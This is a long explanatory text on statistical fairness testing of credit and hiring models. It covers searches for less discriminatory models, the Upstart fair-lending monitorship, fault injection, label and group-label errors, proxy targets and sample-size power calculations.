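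A developer doesn't know the true distribution of gaps, so Hays and colleagues supply an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on the expected gain as the search proceeds. The algorithm usually ran for tens of models more than necessary, and for even more on mortgage data. The developer can show the result to a court or its own compliance staff as evidence that it searched enough. That evidence covers only the training process the developer chose to repeat, so a different set of inputs might still have done better.

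In practice, a search gains much less than the 20% spread suggests. Laufer and colleagues simulated searches of up to 100 candidates, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and measured its gap again on another. On the census data, the average reduction in the selection-rate gap ranged from 0.6 percentage points, for a random forest with new seeds, to 4.5 points, for a decision tree retrained on resampled records. (A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages many such trees.) The random forest also gained a little utility, while logistic regression, a simpler method, lost some. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search did not reduce it significantly.

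### Drop-one analysis and wide search

Drop-one analysis, the main method that lenders described in interviews, is a very narrow version of this search. With 30 inputs, removing one at a time tests only 30 of more than a billion possible combinations. The method also works poorly when inputs overlap. If postcode and distance to the nearest branch carry much the same information, removing either one changes little because the model relies on the other, and drop-one analysis never removes both.

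Testing inputs one at a time is easy to follow, because a lawyer can see which input caused the gap and ask whether the lender needs it. A wide search may return a model that differs from the original in dozens of inputs and settings, with no obvious reason for the improvement. The lender then has to examine the inputs again, because models with similar results can rely on very different information. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax history.

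On balance, the case for a wide search is strong, at least for models with many inputs. But the more models a lender compares, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one did well by chance. This risk is very small with 30 candidates chosen by a fixed rule.

### How a search can mislead

Suppose a lender trains 100 candidates that all have a true impact ratio of 0.78. It measures each with some error, because its test data contain a limited number of people, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.04. If they are independent and follow a normal curve, the largest of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero:

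expected best result = 0.78 + 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.88

The lender would announce a model that comfortably clears the four-fifths rule, even though it had found no improvement. The best of 10 candidates would measure about 0.84, and the best of 1,000 about 0.91. A standard deviation of 0.04 is also fairly optimistic. With the lender's 1,000 applications it is about 0.07, and reducing it to 0.04 would take about 3,400 applications.

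In practice the errors aren't independent, because the lender tests all its candidates on the same people. If the test set happens to contain unusually strong applicants from group B, every candidate looks better. This shared error can't help one candidate beat another, so it weakens the effect. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the expected best result becomes

0.78 + 2.5 × 0.04 × √(1 − ρ)

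which is 0.83 for a correlation of 0.75. The shared error remains in the result, though, and may flatter or penalise the whole batch.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) named the problem after p-hacking, the practice of analysing data in different ways until a result looks significant. A developer can d-hack deliberately or while honestly looking for the fairest model. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained four types of model to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

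On Boston mortgage data, logistic regression was the least fair model type, with an average gap of 20% against 9–11% for the others. But on its best split, its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of any type on that split. On the German credit data, its gap averaged 9.2% but was 0.8% on its best split. A developer that ran the test once, on the Boston split, would have chosen the least fair type in good faith, and a dishonest developer could have searched for a split that gave this result.

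The most reliable remedy is to test the winner on the third part of the data in the lender's search. The winner's luck came from the data used to compare candidates and doesn't carry over to new people, so the expected result of this final check is the true 0.78. This works only if the lender looks once. If it rejects the winner after a bad result, tries the runner-up and repeats the process, the final check becomes another round of selection. The lender therefore needs to limit how often anyone may use those records, or collect new ones. The cap that one lender put on its automatic bias estimator, to stop modellers from working out applicants' race, also limits this kind of luck.

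A developer with too little data to set some aside can correct for the number of candidate models. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, this raises the threshold for a significant improvement from a z of 1.96 to about 3.5. Averaging results over several splits of the data would have exposed the weakness of logistic regression in the Boston data. Black, Gillis and Hall also want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run, so that readers know whether the reported model was chosen from three candidates or 3,000.

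Even an honest search will often miss the model that proves fairest on new data. On the census data, the model that Laufer and colleagues selected had the smallest gap on new data in 30% to 73% of searches, depending on the type of model. On the German data it did so in only 0.4% to 1.8% of searches, about the same as picking one of 100 models at random. They conclude that it may be unwise to penalise a company for considering and rejecting a model that later proved fairer.

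The same problem affects anyone who challenges a model with an alternative built after the fact. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, some decision rule has perfect accuracy on the developer's old data and no gap between groups among the people evaluated since. One such rule approves only those who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. No court would accept this rule, but it passes any test based only on measured results. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) by how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on people it hasn't yet evaluated.

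### The Upstart monitorship

The best-documented dispute over an LDA concerns Upstart, a US company whose models assess personal loans for banks and investors. The models use information about borrowers' education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could penalise graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor and publish the results.

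A no-action letter from the CFPB already required Upstart to test its model periodically for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory alternatives. Before the monitor began its tests, the company also switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly serve one racial group.

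The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race. But it reported in 2021 that Black applicants were less likely to be approved than white applicants, by a margin that was both statistically and practically significant. It defined practical significance as an impact ratio below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The public reports omit the ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information. Upstart responded that its model was one of the fairest on the market and that the disparity was an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

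Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the wide search that the gap prompted. The monitor used an optimisation method to find combinations of inputs that reduced the gap, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it many times. It ruled out any candidate that created a new disparity for another group or made an existing one significantly worse. Two alternatives stood out, and the monitor measured their accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which combines the risk of default with the risk of early repayment. A lower score is better.

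| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor computed the impact ratios on 100,000 applicants, so luck in the test data probably explains little of the improvement.

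The monitor based the acceptable amount of extra error on how precisely the original model's error could be measured. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan records into equal parts, training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until it has tested on every part. With five parts, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. If Upstart repeated the test on similar loans, the result would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the first. The monitor reasoned that Upstart, by releasing the model, had accepted any performance in that range. The monitor favoured Model 2 because it fell inside the range and Model 4 did not.

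Upstart rejected the method. Instead, Upstart compares two models on the same parts of the data and tests whether the difference between them is greater than zero. If one part contains many bad loans, both models do worse on it, and that variation cancels out in the difference. A loss of 4.8 points can therefore be real and consistent even though it is well within the 10-point range. Upstart also argued that small losses in accuracy hurt it more than they would hurt a bank, because it depends on outside investors for the money it lends, and they are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

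Upstart's comparison is a better way to find out which model is more accurate. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. To support this, it trained simplified versions of an original and an alternative model on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the original on two of five parts of that later data. The monitor acknowledged that the test was limited because information from the later loans had helped select the alternative's inputs and the data contained no applicants whom Upstart had refused.

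The monitor's range also has a weakness, because it measures statistical noise rather than business importance, and more testing reduces the noise. With the 15 parts that Upstart uses, the range shrinks to about 5 points, although the monitor considered that too narrow. Model 2 would still pass, but barely, and a lender with even more data might have to reject a model that a smaller competitor could adopt.

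The profit estimates address business importance more directly, but they are also disputed. They assume that the original model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor found that the model overestimated defaults. Upstart, which earns a fee on each loan, would have gained from either alternative, while the banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne any losses. The agreement did not settle how much loss was acceptable. The version that the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published asked only for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness".

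Upstart never put Model 2 into use. It updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead of recommending Model 2. The two sides then argued over the method until the monitorship ended in March 2024. In the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a company that requires an alternative to be as accurate as the original would rarely if ever adopt one, because it has tuned the original for accuracy, and that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

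Upstart accepted nearly everything else. It agreed to test every update for disparities and to search for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own search technique, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and feeds them back into training. Upstart plans to use this technique mainly when a ratio falls below 0.80, citing the cost. It says its approach could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not check that claim.

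## Varying the quality of the data

A lender that compares a hundred models on the same records does not learn whether the records are right. An income may be missing, or a repaid loan may appear as a default. The outcome the model predicts may be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, and the lender may have put some applicants in the wrong group. Such faults distort the fairness test as well as the model, because developers usually train and test on parts of the same data.

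### Fault injection

A developer can find out how much a fault matters by creating it on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. For the lender it works like this:

1. Divide the records into a training part and a test part. Train a model on the training part and measure its fairness on the test part.
2. Add a known fault to some of the training records, for example by deleting the incomes of 20% of group B.
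3. Retrain with the same settings and measure again on the same, untouched test records.
4. Repeat with more and less of the fault, and several times at each level, because a new seed alone can shift the impact ratio.

Another version introduces the fault into the test records without changing the model. It estimates how a finished model would treat applicants whose files contain that fault.

Software engineers have long done something similar in mutation testing, where they plant small errors in a program, such as ">" in place of "≥", and check whether their tests catch them. *FairPipes* (Molinier, Temple and Perrouin, 2024) applies this method to the group labels in fairness tests. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents a program for students and researchers. The user picks a dataset, a fault, a type of model and a method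 for correcting unfairness, and the program compares the result with the data as they were before the fault.

In one demonstration, Akpinar and colleagues deleted more and more of one group's training records and applied a standard correction. The corrected model seemed to improve as the damage grew when it was evaluated on the damaged data, but it hardly improved when evaluated on the original data.

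### Missing inputs

Records are incomplete when applicants leave fields blank or when data from different sources fail to match. Many algorithms need a value in every field, so developers either drop the incomplete records or fill the gaps (imputation). If one group has more gaps than another, either choice can create a disparity.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above 30,000, which half of each group has. The lender lacks the incomes of 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and the gaps have nothing to do with what people earn. If it fills every gap with 28,000, it refuses everyone whose income is missing:

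s(A) = 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

s(B) = 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, an impact ratio of 0.67

If it fills the gaps with 32,000, it approves them all:

s(A) = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

s(B) = 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, so that group A now has the lower rate and a ratio of 0.79

Both groups earn the same, and both values are reasonable guesses at a typical income, but the choice between them decides which group fails the four-fifths rule. The audit of pymetrics tested imputation, but many developers treat the fill-in value as a technical detail.

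In practice, gaps seldom arise by pure chance. They may depend on something else in the file, as when one branch forgets to ask for payslips. The lender can then estimate the missing incomes from similar customers. Gaps may also depend on the missing value itself. If people with low or irregular earnings tend to leave the income field blank, the recorded incomes are a poor guide to the missing ones, and the lender has to make an assumption it can't check. A useful stress test therefore creates gaps in each of these patterns and tries more than one way of filling them.

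Akpinar and colleagues tested one such pattern on 60,000 simulated people with three inputs each. In the minority group's training records, they set one input to zero, which was also its average, for a growing share of people. They then measured how often the trained model agreed with the best possible model on new, complete records. Agreement mostly stayed above 95%, but it fell to 63.5% when they set the input to zero for the whole minority group, for whom that input mattered most. The model could apparently still learn to use the input as long as some members of the group had complete records. The result is encouraging for lenders whose old records are incomplete, but it doesn't cover new applicants with missing data, which a lender could test only by removing values from the test records too.

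A gap can also be informative. Doctors order laboratory tests for patients they are worried about, so a model can learn something from the mere existence of a result. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call this kind of clue a shortcut. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, built a tool named G-AUDIT that screens a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. For each attribute A, such as a patient's age, the hospital or a flag for a missing value, the tool computes two quantities:

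utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

detectability = H(A) − H(A | Â)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y for the outcome. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the outcome. Â is a separate model's guess at the attribute from the inputs alone, so detectability is how well a model could infer the attribute without being given it. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

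In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values. In a collection of skin photographs, the image's height, width and year scored highest on detectability and utility combined, while skin colour had a utility of zero. Image size probably matters because it identifies the camera or the clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a similar case, in which photographs from a cancer clinic often contained a ruler, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

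Drenkow and colleagues use fault injection to estimate the possible damage. They add an artificial attribute that matches the outcome to a chosen degree, train a model, and test it on records where the attribute always indicates the wrong outcome. For some attributes in the intensive-care data, the AUC could fall by as much as 0.2. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.) Real losses should be smaller, since an association seldom reverses completely. *Data AUDIT*, a 2023 forerunner of the tool, used a similar method, inserting marks into medical images.

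A shortcut becomes unfair if it works less well for one group or serves as a proxy for group membership. The tool scores both shortcuts and sound predictors highly, so someone who knows the field has to tell them apart.

### Wrong outcome labels

A label is the outcome recorded for a person, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Some labels are wrong because clerks mistype them or managers rate staff unfairly. Suppose an employer has records on 100 people in each of two groups, A and B. Half of each group is qualified, but the records list 10 of group B's 50 qualified people as unqualified. One model decides every case correctly, and another copies the records.

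| | Correct model | Copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in A and B | 50 and 50 | 50 and 40 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy according to the records | 95% | 100% |
| False positive rate in A and B according to the records | 0% and 17% | 0% and 0% |
| Qualified people rejected in A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 |

According to the records, the correct model wrongly selects 10 of the 60 unqualified people in group B and no unqualified people in group A, so it appears to favour group B. The copying model appears to make no errors, and its impact ratio is just high enough to pass the four-fifths rule. An employer that relied on accuracy and error rates would release the copying model, which rejects 10 qualified people.

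The impact ratio ranks the two models correctly here because it ignores the labels. But this result depends on the facts invented for the example. If only 40 people in group B were really qualified, the copying model would be the correct one, and its impact ratio would still be 0.80.

Correcting a model for unfairness can make it worse if the data contain errors. Some training methods force a model to satisfy equalized odds, but they measure its error rates against the recorded labels. Suppose these labels are wrong for 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and half of each group is qualified. A perfectly correct model then appears to find only 60% of the qualified people in group A and 80% in group B, so the method rules it out because these rates differ. When Akpinar and colleagues injected different amounts of label error into two groups, the corrected model moved further from the best possible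 one as the difference between the amounts grew.

*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) is the broadest measurement so far, with 15 datasets and 22 types of model. It compares random noise, which flips labels regardless of whose they are, with biased noise, which flips 30% of the labels in one subgroup, mostly in one direction. The subgroups, such as a racial minority or people in poverty, made up a fifth to a third of each dataset, so biased noise changed only 6–10% of all labels.

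Random noise did little harm to the better models. The average accuracy of CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6% when 30–40% of labels were wrong. Biased noise did much more harm to fairness, even though it involved far fewer errors. It widened the gap in true positive rates by 0.22 on average, and the gap in selection rates by up to 0.14, depending on the model.

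Fairness often worsened without a clear drop in accuracy. On data for predicting unemployment, accuracy stayed near 97% while the gap in true positive rates for logistic regression rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. The rarer outcome makes up about 3.5% of that dataset, so a model that never predicted it would be about as accurate. Fairness also worsened under methods designed to improve it. Under one that searches for equal error rates, the gap in true positive rates grew by 169%.

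Jackson and colleagues chose a severe error rate of 30% to get a clear signal, and a lender's files may contain far fewer errors. Only one of the datasets concerned lending, and none concerned hiring. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of noise is large enough to matter, and a developer that flips labels at random and sees little change has tested only the easier kind.

Even random errors can affect groups differently. If each label has a probability e of being wrong, a group with base rate b appears to have the base rate

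b′ = b × (1 − e) + (1 − b) × e

and the difference between two groups shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, the lender's base rates of 75% and 45% turn into 60% and 48%. Of the people listed as having repaid, 12.5% in group A and 34% in group B actually defaulted, so the model has much worse examples of good borrowers in group B. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, random noise of 30% nearly doubled one simple model's gap in error rates by veteran status, from 0.065 to 0.124. In another dataset it slightly narrowed the gap between groups.

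A developer can check the labels for problems before training a model. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, suggest computing the impact ratio on the labels as if they were decisions. When they varied the training data, this ratio and the trained model's ratio tended to rise and fall together, although the correlation was statistically significant in only 15 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute. For the employer, the labels give a ratio of 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, which is a reason to examine group B's records but doesn't show whether they are wrong.

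### A wrongly chosen target

An accurate label can still describe the wrong thing, because the outcome a developer trains a model to predict, called the target, is often a substitute for something harder to measure. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial algorithm that helped a large US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict how much their care would cost.

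The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They tested the scores for calibration by comparing the average outcomes of Black and White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but it failed when illness was the outcome. At the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8.

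The reason is that the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. As a rough comparison, Black patients across the whole sample averaged 1.90 active conditions and cost $8,442 a year, or about $4,400 per condition. White patients averaged 1.20 and cost $7,540, or about $6,300 per condition. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased*.

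Cleaner data would not have helped, because the costs were correct. For the same reason, the algorithm would have passed a fairness test that compared its predictions with actual costs. To expose this fault, the developer has to train the model to predict a different target, using the same people and inputs, and see who moves up or down the list. An employer could do this with managers' ratings as one target and sales figures as the other. If the two targets select very different numbers of people from group B, the employer has to decide which target better represents good work.

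*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method for comparing targets using little data. AEquity estimates how many records a simple neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimate differs clearly between the Black and White patients whom a target places at high risk, they are probably different kinds of patient, and the target may not mean the same thing in both groups.

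Gulamali and colleagues tried the method on the health-care case with 1,024 patients and three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Models could predict all three about equally well. For total costs, the estimated number of records needed for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a log2 scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. For chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method therefore picked the target that better reflects health needs. But it can only choose among the targets the developer supplies, and two groups can look alike on a target that is wrong for both. They also acknowledge that the method cannot pinpoint why a dataset is biased.

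### Wrong or missing group labels

Nearly all fairness measures require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Lenders that have to infer race often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, taken from census data, and adjusts it for the applicant's address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

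Here r is the racial group, s is the surname, g is the neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all racial groups r′. P(g | r) is the share of the country's group r population that lives in neighbourhood g.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group B but only 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is

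(0.40 × 3) ÷ (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.67

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. The lender can then assign everyone above a cut-off to group B, or count this applicant as two-thirds of a person in group B and one-third in group A.

Assigning each person to a single group produces errors, and their effect depends on who is misplaced. The lender in the earlier example has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose the method places 80 members of group A in group B, and 60 members of group B in group A. In the first case below, the misplaced people are approved at the same rates as the rest of their true group. In the second, the 60 misplaced members of group B live in richer, mostly group A neighbourhoods and 60% of them get a loan, while only 30% of the 80 misplaced members of group A do.

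| | True groups | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors linked to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate of A | 50% | 49% | 53% |
| Selection rate of B | 38% | 42% | 29% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The decisions are the same in all three columns. When errors in inferring people's groups are unrelated to approval, they mix the groups and hide a disparity that fails the four-fifths rule, but errors linked to neighbourhood exaggerate the disparity. A lender therefore can't assume that inferred groups give a cautious estimate of the gap.

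Counting people as fractions avoids the cut-off but can understate the gap between groups. If members of group B get fewer loans than members of group A with the same surname and neighbourhood, the method spreads the lower approval rate over both groups. A lender that also sells mortgages can measure this error because its mortgage applicants have stated their race. It can infer their race from names and addresses, then compare the impact ratio based on inferred race with the one based on stated race. The result may not apply to car loans if the borrowers differ.

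Employers can ask applicants for their group, but some will decline. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 loan applicants in the example had declined, and the lender approved 20 of them and refused the other 20. Among the rest, it approved 385 of 770 in group A and 71 of 190 in group B. If the 20 who were approved all belong to group A and the 20 who were refused all belong to group B, the impact ratio is 0.66. If the groups are reversed, the ratio is 0.89. Neither extreme is likely, but with 4% of the group labels missing, the lender can't be certain whether it passes the four-fifths test.

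Molinier and colleagues tested how sensitive seven types of model are to group labels, with 53,900 runs on well-known census, credit and criminal justice datasets. They trained each type with default and with tuned settings, then changed only the test records. They shuffled a protected attribute such as sex or age among some people, gave some a new value such as "null", gave everyone the same value, or evened out the group sizes. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, were hardly sensitive to these changes. Decision trees and small neural networks were the most sensitive, though tuning made the trees much more stable.

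For one attribute in the census data, altering the values improved nearly every model's fairness scores but lowered its accuracy. Part of the improvement may come from how Molinier and colleagues measured it. They recomputed the scores on the altered records, and shuffling people between groups makes the groups more alike, which narrows the measured gap even if no decision changes. The fall in accuracy suggests that decisions changed too, because the models used the attribute as an input. A developer can separate these effects by altering the attribute only in the model's input, and then only in the data the test uses to form groups.

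### Faults in the starting data

Fault injection needs to start with correct data, but real records usually contain faults. Akpinar and colleagues treat the original data as correct and advise using their sandbox on artificial data, unless the user thoroughly understands the faults in a real dataset. Otherwise, the injected fault is added to existing ones, and the measurement taken before injection is wrong.

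The employer's files list 40 qualified people in group B. That number may be correct, or 50 may be qualified and the records wrong about 10 of them. The files are identical in both cases, so the employer can't determine which is true from the files alone. Injecting errors shows what would follow if the employer's suspicion were right. This method also covers only the faults that someone suspected. A developer who had never questioned cost as a measure of illness would have had no reason to try another target.

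A developer can still calculate how many errors it would take to overturn a result. In the lending example, the model refused 40% of the people who repaid in each group. Suppose some of the 88 people in group B whom the model refused and the files list as defaulters had in fact repaid. If there were k of them, the true false negative rate in group B would be

(36 + k) ÷ (90 + k)

which exceeds 45% once k reaches 9. The finding of equal error rates therefore depends on fewer than nine such mistakes among 110 listed defaulters, and the lender can judge whether its files are that reliable.

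To find out, the employer needs evidence from outside its files. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking a sample of labels from sensitive subgroups by hand. If the employer re-examined 30 of the 60 people in group B listed as unqualified, it should find about five mistakes, compared with none among 30 such people in group A. The reviewers would have to interview the candidates again or look at their work, because relying on the old ratings would probably lead them to the same mistakes.

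## Varying the make-up of the groups

The lender's impact ratio of 0.76 comes from 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. Even if the data on them has no errors, next year's applicants will differ. The lender can simulate this by changing each group's share of the test set, changing which members of a group it includes, or dividing the groups more finely. These changes affect the ratio in different ways, so a developer that makes several at once can't tell which one changed it.

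### Group shares

If the model and the cut-off score stay fixed, changing the shares alone does nothing to the impact ratio. The lender's model approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B however many people each group contributes, as long as the new members resemble the old ones. Only the overall approval rate moves. If group B makes up a share π of the applicants,

overall approval rate = 0.50 − 0.12 × π

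which gives 47.6% when group B is a fifth of the pool and 44% when it is half.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) bases a definition of fairness on how a model's overall selection rate changes with the mix of groups. In its example, a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the second group's share rises from 0% to 100%. The slope of that line is the gap between the two groups' selection rates, so if the rates are equal, the overall rate doesn't depend on the mix.

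Shares do matter when the cut-off is a percentile of the pool. Take an employer that invites the top half of 1,000 applicants and uses the same scoring model on two pools (invented figures):

| | 800 from A, 200 from B | 500 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed to reach the top half | 62 | 60 |
| Invited from A | 420 (52.5%) | 270 (54%) |
| Invited from B | 80 (40%) | 230 (46%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.85 |

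Group B scores lower, so raising its share of the pool lowers the score needed to reach the top half. In this example, the lower cut-off admits applicants who scored 60 or 61, who make up 6% of group B but only 1.5% of group A. As a result, the same model fails the four-fifths rule in one pool and passes it in the other. The hiring vendor pymetrics sorted applicants by percentile and tested on equal proportions of each group. A vendor that does both, and recomputes the percentile for every client's pool, could measure a ratio of 0.85 in its test and produce 0.76 in use. It can avoid the problem by fixing the cut-off as a score, or by testing on the mixes its clients expect.

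Group shares also matter if the developer retrains on the new mix. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) took public datasets, found the subgroup that lowered the fairness score, and trained models on a growing percentage of that subgroup's records. Accuracy for the subgroup tended to rise with more records. Results were most erratic for subgroups of one or two people.

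Finally, the groups' shares affect how precisely the gap in approval rates can be measured. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the gap is about 3 percentage points if the groups are equal in size, 4 points if they are split 800 to 200, and 7 points if they are split 950 to 50. A balanced test set is therefore a good choice as long as the cut-off is a fixed score. The choice of statistical test can matter even more. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests for a difference in prediction error, varying the minority's share of a simulated sample of 500 people. One test still detected differences well when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while the other detected little at any share.

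### Which members of a group

Suppose half of the lender's 200 applicants in group B are salaried and half are self-employed. If the model approves 56% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed, the group's approval rate is 38%. If the test file came from a branch where three quarters of group B were salaried, the rate would be 47% and the impact ratio 0.94. With the opposite mix, the rate would be 29% and the ratio 0.58. Group B makes up a fifth of the file in every case, so a test set can match the population's group shares and still misrepresent the make-up of those groups. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) warns that even a randomly chosen test set may not reflect the population, in which case the fairness test produces a plausible but wrong result.

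Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty, in *Robustness of Fairness*, measured how much a model's accuracy and fairness results vary with the people who happen to be in the test set. They trained models on the COMPAS data and on German loan records. For each model, they built 800 test sets by resampling the held-out people (1,150 in the COMPAS data). A basic COMPAS model had an average accuracy of 62%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across the test sets. Its gap in true positive rates between Black and white defendants averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The gap varies more because it uses only the people who went on to reoffend, and because it combines the errors of two estimates.

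When Kamp and colleagues corrected the COMPAS models to equalize true positive rates, the variance of the gap usually fell by half or more. Much of that drop probably occurred because they recorded the size of the gap without its sign. A normally distributed quantity centred on zero loses 64% of its variance when its negative values are made positive, so the corrected models may have been nearly as sensitive as before to which people were in the test set.

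A developer can also report a worst case instead of a single estimate. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the largest unfairness in any population within a set distance of the test sample. It tested the method 10,000 times on a credit dataset, each time drawing 1,000 records, training a model and comparing the worst case with the model's unfairness on the full dataset. The worst case was usually higher, so it served as a cautious upper limit. The developer still has to choose the distance, and a small one gives a worst case close to the ordinary estimate.

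### Sample size and power

With a quarter of its file (100 of 200 approved in group A and 19 of 50 in group B), the lender gets the same rates of 50% and 38%, but the standard error of the gap doubles to 0.079 and z falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight, so the lender has shown neither that the model disadvantages group B nor that it is fair. The important quantity is the test's power, the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. If the true rates are 50% and 38%, a test on 200 and 50 people gives a significant result only about a third of the time, compared with about 86% of the time for a test on 800 and 200. A lender that relied on significance could therefore improve its chance of passing by testing on fewer people.

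The four-fifths rule on its own errs in the other direction. Even if the model truly approves half of each group, the small file gives a ratio below 0.8 for one group or the other about one time in six, and the large file does so less than one time in a hundred. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that ignoring sampling error also makes the rule practical to enforce.

A developer can work out in advance how many people it needs. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

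n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s(A)(1 − s(A)) + s(B)(1 − s(B))] ÷ (s(A) − s(B))²

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, a common target.

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 385 |
| 50% and 38% | 0.76 | about 265 |
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | about 90 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,700 |

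Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people the test needs. The last row would apply to an employer that shortlists one applicant in twenty. That row's impact ratio is the same as the second row's, but the test needs about 17 times as many people because the gap is only one percentage point.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest gap that a finished test could reliably have found. With 200 and 50 people, it is 2.8 × 0.079, or about 22 percentage points. Developers ought to publish this figure beside every "no significant difference". Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean result can mean that no disparity exists, that the test looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and that the output is identical in each case. They examined 16 simulated disease models for gaps along 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. The number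 of diseases with a significant gap correlated only moderately with the size of the gap (a rank correlation of 0.56), and more strongly (0.78) with the gap divided by the smallest gap the test could detect. Which gaps are reported as significant therefore depends partly on how large the groups are.

Estimating error rates takes more data than estimating selection rates because each error rate is calculated only from people with a particular outcome. The lender found that its model refused 40% of repayers in both groups, but group B contained only 90 repayers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +11 percentage points, so the matching figures are weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

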